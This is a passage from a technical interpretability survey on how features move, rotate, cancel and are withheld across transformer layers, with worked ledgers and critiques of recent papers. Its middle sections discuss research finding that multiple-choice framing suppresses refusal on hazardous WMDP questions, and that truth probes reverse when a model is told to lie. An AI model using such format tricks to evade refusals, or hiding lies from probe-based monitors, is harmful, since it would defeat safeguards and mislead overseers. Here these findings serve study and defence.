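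He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update $\Delta$ into a part parallel to the incoming state $z$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$z + \Delta = (1+\alpha)\,z + \Delta_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta\cdot z}{\|z\|^2} .$$

They then rescaled each part in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Removing the perpendicular parts raised perplexity by tens of thousands for the attention updates and by millions for the MLP updates. Changing the parallel parts did much less harm, though it did the most harm in the MLP updates.

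Some of this asymmetry follows from normalisation. As long as $1+\alpha$ is positive, the parallel part only rescales the stream, so it leaves every normalised projection unchanged, like the earlier component that added half the stream back into it. It only affects how large the stream is relative to later writes. Any change that a single layer makes to a feature's share of the stream therefore comes from the perpendicular part. This is true whether the layer cancels the feature, rotates it into another direction or dilutes it with unrelated content, so the split can't be used to distinguish these cases.

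The perpendicular part of an update can also erase a feature rather than add new content, although *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "novel" part. Image classifiers trained with only this part added to the stream were more accurate in most of the paper's comparisons, by 4.3 percentage points for a mid-sized vision transformer on ImageNet. Even in such a network, a block that outputs $-8u$ in the example above would lower the projection from 8 to about 0.3.

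*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) uses a different split, separating the part of each token's next state that can be predicted from its current state alone from the prediction error. The predictions come from maps fitted to similar states. The predictable part dominates, but larger errors go with larger changes in the model's output when the prediction replaces the real state. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. The error helps locate layers that do something a tokenwise map misses, but it doesn't identify which features they affect. The fitted maps can also rotate and rescale the state, so a feature can change direction entirely within the predictable part.

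### How far directions turn with depth

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) is the largest survey of concept directions across layers. Its second version, from August 2026, covers 17 concepts, such as negation and sentiment, in 29 base models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each of the 493 combinations, Henry took about 250 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and computed the normalised difference of class means at the last token of every layer. He also measured how well the two classes separate at each layer, and split the network into segments at the low points between peaks in that separation. He then compared the directions at the start and end of each segment.

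The mean cosine between the entry and exit directions was 0.285, and the cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations. To see how much of this could be estimation error, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the mean cosine between the two estimates was 0.970. If directions did not change, and the estimates at entry and exit were equally good, the entry–exit cosine would be close to 0.970.

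The entry estimates are probably worse, though. Henry measured the 0.970 at the layer where separation peaks, whereas a segment starts at a low point or at the first layer, where the concept may hardly have formed. He doubts that noise explains the whole gap. If errors at entry and exit are independent, noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.285 only if the two half-sample estimates at entry agreed at roughly 0.05 or less. Still, 0.285 may overstate how far a direction turns once a probe can read the concept well, the relevant case when a feature later disappears.

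The figure also depends on how finely the method divides the network, since longer segments tend to have lower cosines (correlation −0.53). The largest change across a single layer hardly depends on segment length. Measured as one minus the cosine, it averaged 0.38, or about 52°.

The method estimates each layer's direction separately, so "rotation" here means that the estimates from two layers differ. The feature may have turned, or another feature that distinguishes the same sentences may have replaced it. Henry also takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged.

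A noise check should come before any claim of rotation. For example, half-sample estimates for Gemma-2-2B agreed at only 0.760, which Henry attributes to having too few sentence pairs for that model family, not to unusual behaviour in the model. The check takes a few lines of code for any feature.

If a direction settled at a particular layer, that would be the natural place to re-estimate it, but Henry's data don't provide good evidence of such a layer. Removing the concept's direction just after a segment ended reduced the final separation more than removing it at the separation peak in 341 of 493 combinations (69.2%). However, removal at a later layer leaves the model less depth in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared the layers just after a segment ended with others at similar depth, and matched the number of layers, removal just after a segment ended had the larger effect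 in only 263 of 493 combinations (53.3%), no better than chance. An earlier control had given 94.5%, but it compared removal at several layers with removal at one, usually shallower, layer. The layer for a new estimate should therefore be chosen to suit the question, for example the layer a monitor reads.

Other measurements of how much a direction rotates between layers vary widely. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the absolute cosine between a steering direction's versions at different layers falls from about 0.5 at two layers apart to near that of random vectors at eight, in all four models tested. A direction for a risk-related persona was the exception, and its cosine stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 even at 14 to 16 layers apart. By contrast, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025)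 cites earlier work in which most sparse-autoencoder features in the residual stream stayed relatively unchanged across layers.

Both can be true, because most features in a dictionary may be stable while those that a layer actively transforms are not. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where a residual stream feature and an MLP output feature jointly predict a feature one layer later, and confirmed them by removing the MLP feature. In 88.0% of the strong cases in Pythia-160M, the later feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with each of its two predictors. In a preliminary run on Gemma-3-4B, the share was 53.6%. Matching features across layers by cosine similarity alone would miss most of these links.

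### A turn that all features share

Some rotation may have little to do with any one feature. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine 12-layer models with the GPT-2 Small architecture and analysed the five that trained successfully. He fitted a single rotation between adjacent layers using ordinary token states, without reference to any concept. This rotation predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they did not change. The turn is about 29° per layer. If successive turns were unrelated, a direction's cosine with its original would fall to 0.3 after about nine layers.

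Oskin traces the turn to the best linear approximation of a layer's write, $w \approx Ax$. If the stream contains $p\,u$, this approximation adds $p\,Au$. Any matrix splits into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $K$, where $K^{\top} = -K$, and

$$u\cdot Au = u\cdot Su + u\cdot Ku = u\cdot Su ,$$

because $u\cdot Ku$ is always zero. So the antisymmetric part moves the feature at right angles to its current direction and contributes nothing to the ledger along $u$. In Oskin's models this part makes up nearly as large a share of $A$ as it would in a random matrix.

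*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) finds that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of the state it received. A write made before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one made in the last third of the network keeps up to eight tenths. These figures come from small models, but they suggest checking, as a control, whether unrelated features rotate by a similar amount between the same two depths before attributing a rotation to particular components.

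The model's answer behaves differently from the concept directions. In Oskin's models, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change across layers 8 to 11. About 64% of the resulting state was new content, and the norm grew by a factor of 1.74, whereas a rotation preserves the norm. He concludes that late layers write the prediction as new content instead of rotating earlier content towards the output.

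### Reversal under an instruction to lie

Absolute cosines discard the sign, which can matter a great deal. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the difference vector between true and false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to lie. The two vectors were nearly parallel in early layers, but from around layer 9 they moved apart, becoming orthogonal and then nearly opposite. The same pattern appeared with instructions to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and in a task about left and right from another person's viewpoint.

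A probe trained on honest late-layer states would therefore label many true statements false when the model is lying. Attributing the change in projection along the old direction can detect a reversal, but not a 90-degree rotation. To move the projection from 8 to −8, the components must add a total of −16 along $u$, twice as much as they would to cancel it to zero.

However, the pattern does not require any direction to turn. Suppose the stream holds truth along a fixed direction $t$ and the answer the model is about to give along another fixed direction $s$, at right angles to the first. A true statement leads to "true" under honesty and "false" under lying, so the two difference vectors are $\alpha t + \beta s$ and $\alpha t - \beta s$. Their cosine is

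$$\frac{\alpha^2-\beta^2}{\alpha^2+\beta^2} .$$

As later layers write more of the answer, $\beta$ grows, and the cosine falls from 1 through 0 towards −1. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials where the model followed its instruction, which ties the answer to the truth value in this way. Training separate probes for truth and the answer, on data that includes trials where the model was told to lie but didn't, would help distinguish the two accounts.

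### Moved or computed afresh

A new probe shows that the information is readable along $u'$, but not how it got there. Head 3 might have read the feature along $u$ and written it along $u_\perp$, or it might have recomputed the feature from the prompt. Both can produce the same state, so probing that state cannot distinguish them. As with the slope test for cancellers, a strong correlation between the early projection and head 3's score would not distinguish them either.

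Patching out the old direction tests whether the new write depends on it. In head 3's input, the researcher replaces the projection onto $u$ with its average on inputs without the feature, at every position the head reads. The rest of the input, the normalisation scale and the attention weights stay fixed. If the head's score along $u_\perp$ drops from 6 to near 0, the information moved from the old direction to the new one. If it stays at 6, the head does not depend on $u$ for this write. As a control, the researcher removes a component of the same size along a random direction. Giving an input without the feature a projection of 8 onto $u$ tests whether $u$ is enough to trigger the write.

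The order of the layers can rule out some routes. If head 3 runs after head 1 and MLP 1 have removed most of the feature at that position, head 3 must read the feature at another position or depend on a component that read it earlier. Patching only head 3's input would miss the second route, so the researcher can also remove $u$ from the whole stream at the earlier depth and let every later component respond. If the new write survives the patch to head 3's input but not the removal from the whole stream, an intermediate component probably passed the information on.

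A write that persists under both patches does not prove fresh computation, because reading and writing directions can differ, so removing $u$ may leave part of the old feature in place. Repeating the patch with the difference of class means in place of $u$ covers the most likely alternative direction.

In experiments close to this test, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic properties from one layer and trained new probes on all the later ones. Removing part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word itself left unmasked, lowered the later probes' accuracy by only about 6 to 13 percentage points. Later layers evidently rebuilt much of the property from the information that remained, as in the astronomy model described earlier.

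Henry's removal experiments suggest the opposite. In Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, he removed concept directions at the ends of the earlier segments and measured separation after the last one. Separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by an average of 0.15 to 0.40 depending on the model. The later representation therefore depends at least partly on the earlier direction or on something else the removal disturbed. Henry draws no conclusion about causal order. Because the removal acts on the whole residual stream, it also does not show which component carried the information.

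Yang and colleagues patched heads instead of directions, inserting the average outputs of a few middle-layer heads from lying runs into honest runs. Both the answers and the difference vectors shifted towards those of the lying runs. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude only that the rotation and the behaviour share a cause. Their patch replaces the heads' entire output, so it does not test whether the heads read the truth direction.

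*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) describes a way to screen many features with less compute. It fits a linear map from an earlier stream to a later one and checks how well the map predicts a given sparse-autoencoder feature. A good prediction, backed by an intervention, counts as evidence of transport, while a poor prediction suggests that later layers built the feature or recomputed it nonlinearly. Transport was strongest over short distances and weakened with depth. But a linear map can use every direction in the earlier stream, so a good prediction shows that the information was linearly available there, not that it came from $u$. The most important features therefore still need to be tested with the patch on $u$.

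## Gating, where a component withholds its write

In gating, a head that normally writes the feature withholds it on one input. Its score along $u$ is then close to zero, just like the scores of the many heads that have nothing to do with the feature. Gating therefore leaves no negative score, unlike cancellation and rotation, where some component has to take the feature out of its old direction.

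### Two routes to the same reading

Suppose a projection starts at 0 and head A normally adds 6 to it. On two other inputs with the same property, a probe measures a projection of only 0.3.

| | Reference input | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection at the earlier depth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | +6 | +0.3 | +6 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0 | 0 | −5.7 |
| Projection at the later depth | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

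On input 2, head B's contribution of −5.7 explains the low reading without any comparison to the reference. On input 1, the contributions also sum exactly to the total, but the only one listed is small and positive, so we can't tell from them that head A is the cause. We find the loss by subtracting the reference column, which gives −5.7 for head A on input 1 and for head B on input 2.

This is the subtraction used for refusal at two token positions, applied here to two inputs. If the projections already differ at the earlier depth, that difference needs its own term.

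A single component can both withhold the feature and write against it. If head A went from +6 to −2, it would withhold 6 units and add 2 opposing ones. With $s_i^{(r)}$ and $s_i^{(t)}$ for the scores of component $i$ on the reference input and the faded one, splitting each score into a positive part $s^+=\max(s,0)$ and a negative part $s^-=\max(-s,0)$ separates the two exactly:

$$s_i^{(r)} - s_i^{(t)} \;=\; \underbrace{\big(s_i^{(r)+} - s_i^{(t)+}\big)}_{\text{withheld}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(s_i^{(t)-} - s_i^{(r)-}\big)}_{\text{opposing}} .$$

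The result depends on where zero lies, so the scores need the baseline correction first.

### Choosing the reference

The reference input and the faded input must both have the property, according to a label that does not come from the probe. A head that writes +6 on harmful requests and 0.3 on a harmless one is not withholding its write, because the harmless request lacks the property.

Comparing inputs with and without the property is still a useful first step because it shows which components normally write the feature. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for refusal in four open models. Attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. The MLP contributions were more spread out, and some went against refusal. The second step is to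 check the feature's usual writers on inputs where the feature is unexpectedly missing.

Averages can hide gating. If head A writes 0.3 on a tenth of the inputs and 6 on the rest, its average is still 5.4. A histogram of its scores would show two separate clusters.

We can also keep the model's input fixed and compare two versions of the model, for example before and after fine-tuning. A component's score may then change because its own weights changed, because the input it receives changed, or both.

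### Attention or content

A head's score is the sum, over source positions, of the attention weight times the projection of the value onto the feature's direction. If head A's usual +6 comes from a single word, the write can disappear because the head puts little attention on that word or because the word's value has little projection onto the feature's direction.

| | Attention weight | Projection of the value | Contribution |
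|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Attention moved away | 0.03 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Content changed | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If both attention and content change, the midpoint formula used earlier for the normalised projection splits the loss between them. For example, a fall from 0.6 × 10 to 0.2 × 4 is a loss of 5.2 units, of which attention accounts for 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and content for 0.4 × 6 = 2.4.

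Attention weights sum to one, so the effect of a shift in attention also depends on where the head attends instead, which is often the first token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that contribute to the stream at some tokens and are dormant at others, where they attend mostly to the first token and add very little. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) proposes that individual MLP neurons control how much a head attends to the first token. If so, an earlier MLP may cause a head to withhold its write.

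*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports one case in a small chat model. The attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction wrote much less to it when their attention moved away from the instruction.

Attention weights alone are not enough for a diagnosis. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that a head can look active from its attention pattern but contribute almost nothing, because the values it attends to are near zero. One of the paper's tests therefore counts a head as inactive if its output is smaller than a set fraction, such as 10%, of the layer's average. Output size is not enough to detect gating either, since a head can write a large vector at right angles to $u$.

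*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) studied prompts that tell Llama-3.1-8B to avoid a concept. At the last token, the concept was most readable in the first few layers and then faded. Averaged over all tokens, it stayed readable through nearly the whole network, though part of that signal comes from the prompt naming the concept. We would expect this if heads had stopped carrying the concept to the last token. However, some middle-layer heads attended more to the concept's tokens under these prompts than under prompts that simply mentioned the concept. The paper did not measure the projections of the values, so these heads could be writing the concept, writing against it, or writing something else.

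In a model that reads from left to right, the value at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position. If two prompts share their first 50 tokens, the values at those positions are identical in both, so a head that gets less of the feature from those positions in one prompt must be attending to them less.

This may explain a difference that Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found between vision-language models. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this one was or what colour strawberries usually are. They identified the few heads that strongly affected the answer. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of these heads' attention that went to the image was 0.19 to 0.24 lower on average when the question was about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, that share was 0.5 to 0.9 for both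 questions, and the paper concludes that the attended content changed instead.

PaliGemma lets image positions attend to the question, so the question can alter the content at those positions. In the other two models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so if the image comes first, its values are the same for both questions. But Lietzow and colleagues did not measure the values' projections, and they summed attention over the whole image, so they would have missed a shift in attention from one part of the image to another.

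### Tracing the cause further back

If attention has moved away, the next step is to find out why. A drop in weight from 0.6 to 0.03 means the log-odds fell by about 3.9. Either that position's attention score fell by 3.9, or the scores of all the others rose by as much. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits each score into a sum over pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. Comparing the terms for the two inputs shows which pairs changed. The scores at the competing positions need the same comparison, but Kamath and colleagues do not yet have an automatic way to find which of those positions are important.

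If the content has changed, the loss happened earlier, at the source position. Since $u\cdot v_j = x_j W_{OV}u^{\top}$, the value's projection onto $u$ equals the stream's projection onto $W_{OV}u^{\top}$ at position $j$. A second ledger along that direction at position $j$ can show whether an earlier component cancelled the feature there. Because the head reads a normalised copy of the stream, growth in the norm at position $j$ can also shrink the value.

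Some models add a third factor, a gate. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by an input-dependent gate before the heads combine. A gate of 0.05 would reduce a write of +6 to +0.3 even if the attention weights and values stayed the same. In models that reweight stored outputs, the weight on each output is another factor to check.

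### Neurons below their threshold

An MLP neuron withholds its write when its input stays below the threshold of its activation function, which is zero for ReLU.

In a gated MLP, either of the neuron's two factors can keep its activation small. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the common SwiGLU version. With $\hat{x}$ for the normalised stream, the activation of neuron $n$ is

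$$g_n = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot\hat{x})\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot\hat{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Conditional enrichment neurons, as the paper calls them, are the natural candidates for gating. Each neuron's input and output vectors point in nearly the same direction, while its gate vector is roughly at right angles to both. In the paper's example, a neuron strengthens the prediction "review" only if the model also predicts a verb. If the stream contains the feature but not the condition, the neuron writes almost nothing. The table shows this for a neuron whose output vector has a projection of 0.5 onto $u$.

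| | $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot\hat{x}$ | $w_{\text{in}}\cdot\hat{x}$ | Activation | Score along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | 4 | 3 | 11.8 | +5.9 |
| Gate closed | −3 | 3 | −0.43 | −0.21 |
| Content missing | 4 | 0.1 | 0.39 | +0.20 |

The two factors play the same roles as attention and content in a head. The closed gate leaves a small negative score because Swish is slightly below zero for negative inputs. Thirty such neurons would together write about −6 along $u$, which someone reading a ledger for one input could easily mistake for cancellation.

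### Putting the write back

Comparing the reference and faded runs shows that a write is missing, but not that its absence matters. Activation patching can test whether it does. We put head A's output from the reference run into the faded run and check whether the feature and the behaviour return. We then put head A's output from the faded run into the reference run and check whether they disappear.

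*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) ran both tests on a set of 32 heads, using clean runs and runs with a signal injected at one position. Giving these heads their injected-run outputs in a clean run made the model report a position more often. Giving them their clean outputs in an injected run suppressed such reports. A second set of heads, which mainly affects which position the model names, could not fully restore the reports while the first set had its clean outputs.

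The most important withheld write may be a small one. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compares politically sensitive prompts with controls that have the same syntax. One head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B attends to the relevant word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in the controls. It contributes less than 1% of the refusal signal at the output and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads, yet disabling it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. If a head like this withheld its write, the later heads could show much larger drops than it does in a comparison across inputs, so it makes sense to start with the earliest missing write.

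### Refusal under multiple-choice questions

Models that often refuse hazardous questions in open-ended form almost never refuse them in multiple-choice form. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026) looked for the cause by comparing the two forms of the same items from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They computed a refusal direction from class means on a separate dataset and measured its cosine with the residual stream. The values below are for layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction was strongest. The two middle rows cover items that the model refused in most open-ended runs.

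| | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Benign control | about 0.03 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful reference | about 0.34 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold reduction. Measured relative to the benign control, the reduction is larger, at roughly 90%, from about 0.085 to less than 0.01.

Attenuation is an unlikely explanation. The cosine is the projection divided by the norm, so the norm would have to be about three times as large for the multiple-choice form, and norms at the end of a prompt vary little in this model. A component that subtracts a constant amount from the refusal projection would not fit either. For open-ended questions, the cosine is higher for items the model refuses more often, and a constant subtraction would preserve those differences, but they disappear for multiple-choice questions. The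 remaining explanations are a withheld write and an early component that removes the refusal signal in proportion to the refusal signal's strength.

Epifantsev and colleagues then ranked heads by how much they raise the logits of the answer letters, and ablated the top ten. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, while the probability of a token that typically starts a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers changed little.

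They interpret this as evidence that choosing an answer competes with refusing. But the ablated heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the gap at layer 11. The model's commitment to a letter, which Epifantsev and colleagues place in layers 15 to 18, also comes too late.

The rise in the refusal token's probability could also come from the softmax, which makes all probabilities sum to one. Suppose the four letters together start with 97% of the probability, and the ablation lowers their logits equally until the correct letter drops to 65%. Every token other than the four letters then becomes about six times as likely, which is close to the rise that Epifantsev and colleagues measured. Ablating random heads does not control for this, because those heads do not support the letters. Comparing the refusal token's logit with those of unrelated tokens would show whether refusal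 itself had become stronger.

The ablation therefore supports competition at the output. The gap at layer 11 is consistent with a withheld write but does not establish one, because Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure what each head writes along the refusal direction. The two forms also had different system prompts, so the answer options may not be the only cause.

Both accounts could be right. The answer options might draw early heads' attention away from the hazardous content, and this competition for attention would then produce the withheld write. A ledger for the first 11 layers on both forms would test this if it split each head's score into attention and content.

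The results for Qwen3-8B are much weaker. The cosines for both forms were near zero at the chosen layer, and the model had refused only 67 of the items. The ablation affected the correct letter less, and the refusal token stayed near zero.

### Withheld and opposing writes in preference training

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal both kinds of change at once. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They ran the models on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and averaged each MLP neuron's activation over the prompts and 20 generated tokens.

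Their direction $u$ is a toxicity probe trained on the last layer. With the sign reversed to match the ledger, the change for neuron $n$ is

$$u\cdot\big(g_n^{\text{after}}d_n^{\text{after}} - g_n^{\text{before}}d_n^{\text{before}}\big).$$

The output vectors $d_n$ hardly moved, with a cosine of 0.99 between their values before and after training, so nearly all the change came from the activations. The projection fell for 52% to 58% of neurons and rose for the rest.

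Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose projection fell and sorted them into four groups, by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. The table gives an invented example of a neuron in each group.

| $u\cdot d_n$ | Activation before → after | Score before → after | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
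| +0.5 | 2.0 → 1.2 | +1.00 → +0.60 | −0.40 | Withheld |
| −0.5 | −0.2 → −0.1 | +0.10 → +0.05 | −0.05 | Withheld |
| +0.5 | −0.1 → −0.2 | −0.05 → −0.10 | −0.05 | Opposing |
| −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.6 | −0.50 → −0.80 | −0.30 | Opposing |

The projection falls by 0.80 in total, of which 0.45 comes from withheld writes and 0.35 from opposing writes. Yang and colleagues instead pair the groups by the direction of the output vector, so they count the second neuron as promoting "anti-toxicity", although it only writes less toxicity than before.

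In Llama-3.1-8B, the two withheld groups contain 51% of the neurons whose projection fell and account for about half of the total reduction. In GPT-2 Medium, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, they contain 57% to 60% of those neurons and account for most of the reduction. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, because a toxic write counts as withheld when its activation moves towards zero. Activations had a slight tendency to do this, which Yang and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean.

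An earlier explanation of DPO was that it mainly dampens a few toxic neurons. To test this, Yang and colleagues took the 256 neurons whose output vectors align best with the probe and set their activations in the original model to their values after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in the toxicity of the generated text. They then did the same for the four groups, adding one group at a time. The percentages for the groups below are calculated from their toxicity scores.

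| Share of DPO's effect | 256 toxic neurons | Both withheld groups | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 98% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 63% | 117% |

The total can exceed 100% because this patch leaves out the neurons whose toxicity projection rose during training. In GPT-2 Medium, the withheld writes alone reproduce almost all of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, they account for about half of the reduction in projection but only 12% of the effect on the text, so a group's share of the reduction can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

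## Where interactions between components defeat the sum

In the preference-training experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, withheld writes made up about half of the fall in the toxicity projection but reproduced only 12% of the effect on the generated text. Such gaps can arise because the sum of scores is exact only for the run that produced it. If a researcher removes one component's contribution, every later component reads a changed residual stream and may write something different, so the original sum does not predict the result.

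### What additivity guarantees

Hewitt states this objection in general form in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$ changes the later writes, because they are computed from the stream through normalisation, attention and MLP nonlinearities. The stream at a later layer is still a sum of writes, but it does not simply shift by $v$ or by some simple function of $v$.

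Hewitt adds that being able to write the final state as a sum means little on its own. In a network without residual connections, the final state is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. The weights matter for attribution, though. A weight of 0 means that an early output is absent from the later state, so the decomposition has only one term. In a transformer, every early write remains in the residual stream, and the list of component contributions can show which later write offset it.

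Hewitt accepts that additive edits often work, perhaps because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow. He asks only that researchers judge each method by its results rather than justify it by the architecture.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) fixed all attention weights and neuron activations at their values from an ordinary run, which turns the model into a linear graph. They scored how strongly each component feeds later attention heads and MLPs, then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and measured the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the scores predicted the damage well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

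A rank correlation shows that the scores put components in roughly the right order, but not that they predict the amount of damage. Chen and colleagues also found that first-layer components scored high on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task, much like a constant bias. Comparing the scores with those from matched baseline inputs helps identify such components.

### A writer and a canceller

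A component's term in the sum can differ greatly from the effect of removing that component. Suppose a writer adds 6 along $u$, and a later canceller reads the projection and writes −0.9 times that value, or −5.4, leaving 0.6. The writer's term is 6, but removing the writer lowers the final projection by only 0.6, because the canceller's −5.4 disappears too.

| | Writer | Canceller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
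| Direct feature attribution | +6 | −5.4 | 0.6 |
| Fall in the projection when removed alone | +0.6 | −5.4 | −4.8 |
| Shapley value | +3.3 | −2.7 | 0.6 |

Removing the writer lowers the projection by only 0.6, a tenth of its score, because the canceller then has nothing to cancel. Let $f$ be the final projection when only the listed components operate. The interaction term measures how far the pair departs from the sum of what each does alone:

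$$f(W,C) - f(W) - f(C) + f(\varnothing) = 0.6 - 6 - 0 + 0 = -5.4 .$$

The Shapley value for each component is its solo effect plus half of the interaction term, so the writer's value is 6 − 2.7 = 3.3 and the canceller's is 0 − 2.7 = −2.7.

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The +6 is the projection the writer added to the stream on this run, and 0.6 is how much less projection a later component would read if the writer were removed. The 3.3 is an average over the two orders in which the components could be added to the model, and no single intervention changes the projection by that amount.

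The interaction in this example arises because what one component writes depends on what another writes. The example contains no nonlinear function, so the interaction would remain in a model without normalisation or thresholds.

### Two inputs and a threshold

Thresholds can cause the opposite error. Suppose a unit writes $\max(0,\, a+b-5)$ along $u$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts two earlier components supply. When both are 4, the unit writes 3. If either is missing, the sum is below 5 and the unit writes 0.

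Each removal therefore lowers the projection by 3, and the two drops add up to 6, twice what the unit wrote. The interaction term is +3 and the Shapley values are 1.5 each. If the earlier components write at right angles to $u$, direct feature attribution assigns zero to them and all 3 to the unit.

A researcher could attribute the unit's output of 3 to its inputs and constant by treating the unit as linear while it is active. This gives +4 for each input and −5 for the constant. These terms correctly sum to 3, but subtracting +4 to predict the effect of removing one input gives −1, a value the unit cannot produce.

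### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Trained models often behave like the writer and canceller. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance for the model's top predicted token by its direct effect and its ablation effect. The direct effect is the layer's direct logit attribution for the predicted token. The ablation effect is the change in that token's logit when they replaced the layer's output at the prompt's last token with its output on other prompts.

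McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, because ablation also deprives later layers of input. For most prompts and layers it did less, and the ablation and direct effects correlated poorly except in late layers. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the top token's logit. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. The later MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

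Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. For the writer in the example above, the corresponding figure along $u$ is −0.6 − (−6) = 5.4.

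In experiments on several model families, self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and noisy. When the same head was removed, the components after it compensated for almost none of its effect on some tokens and overcompensated on others, where the correct token's logit rose.

### Normalisation

Part of this compensation requires no response from any later head or MLP. Let $x$ be the final stream, $S$ the scale by which the last normalisation divides it, and $L$ the output vector of a token, so that the token's logit is $x\cdot L/S$. Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream by $\delta$ and the scale to $S'$. If no other component responds,

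$$\frac{(x+\delta)\cdot L}{S'} - \frac{x\cdot L}{S} \;=\; \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\frac{x\cdot L}{S} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\frac{\delta\cdot L}{S} .$$

The last fraction is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.05. The first term is +0.5 and the second is −1.05, so the logit falls by 0.55 instead of 1. The same formula, with $u$ in place of $L$, applies to any component that reads the feature from the normalised stream.

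The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair, but they measured this as a share of the head's direct effect, not of the self-repair. They limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100% before averaging, so an average of 30% could mean that normalisation offsets the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They advise reading the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

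### Attention

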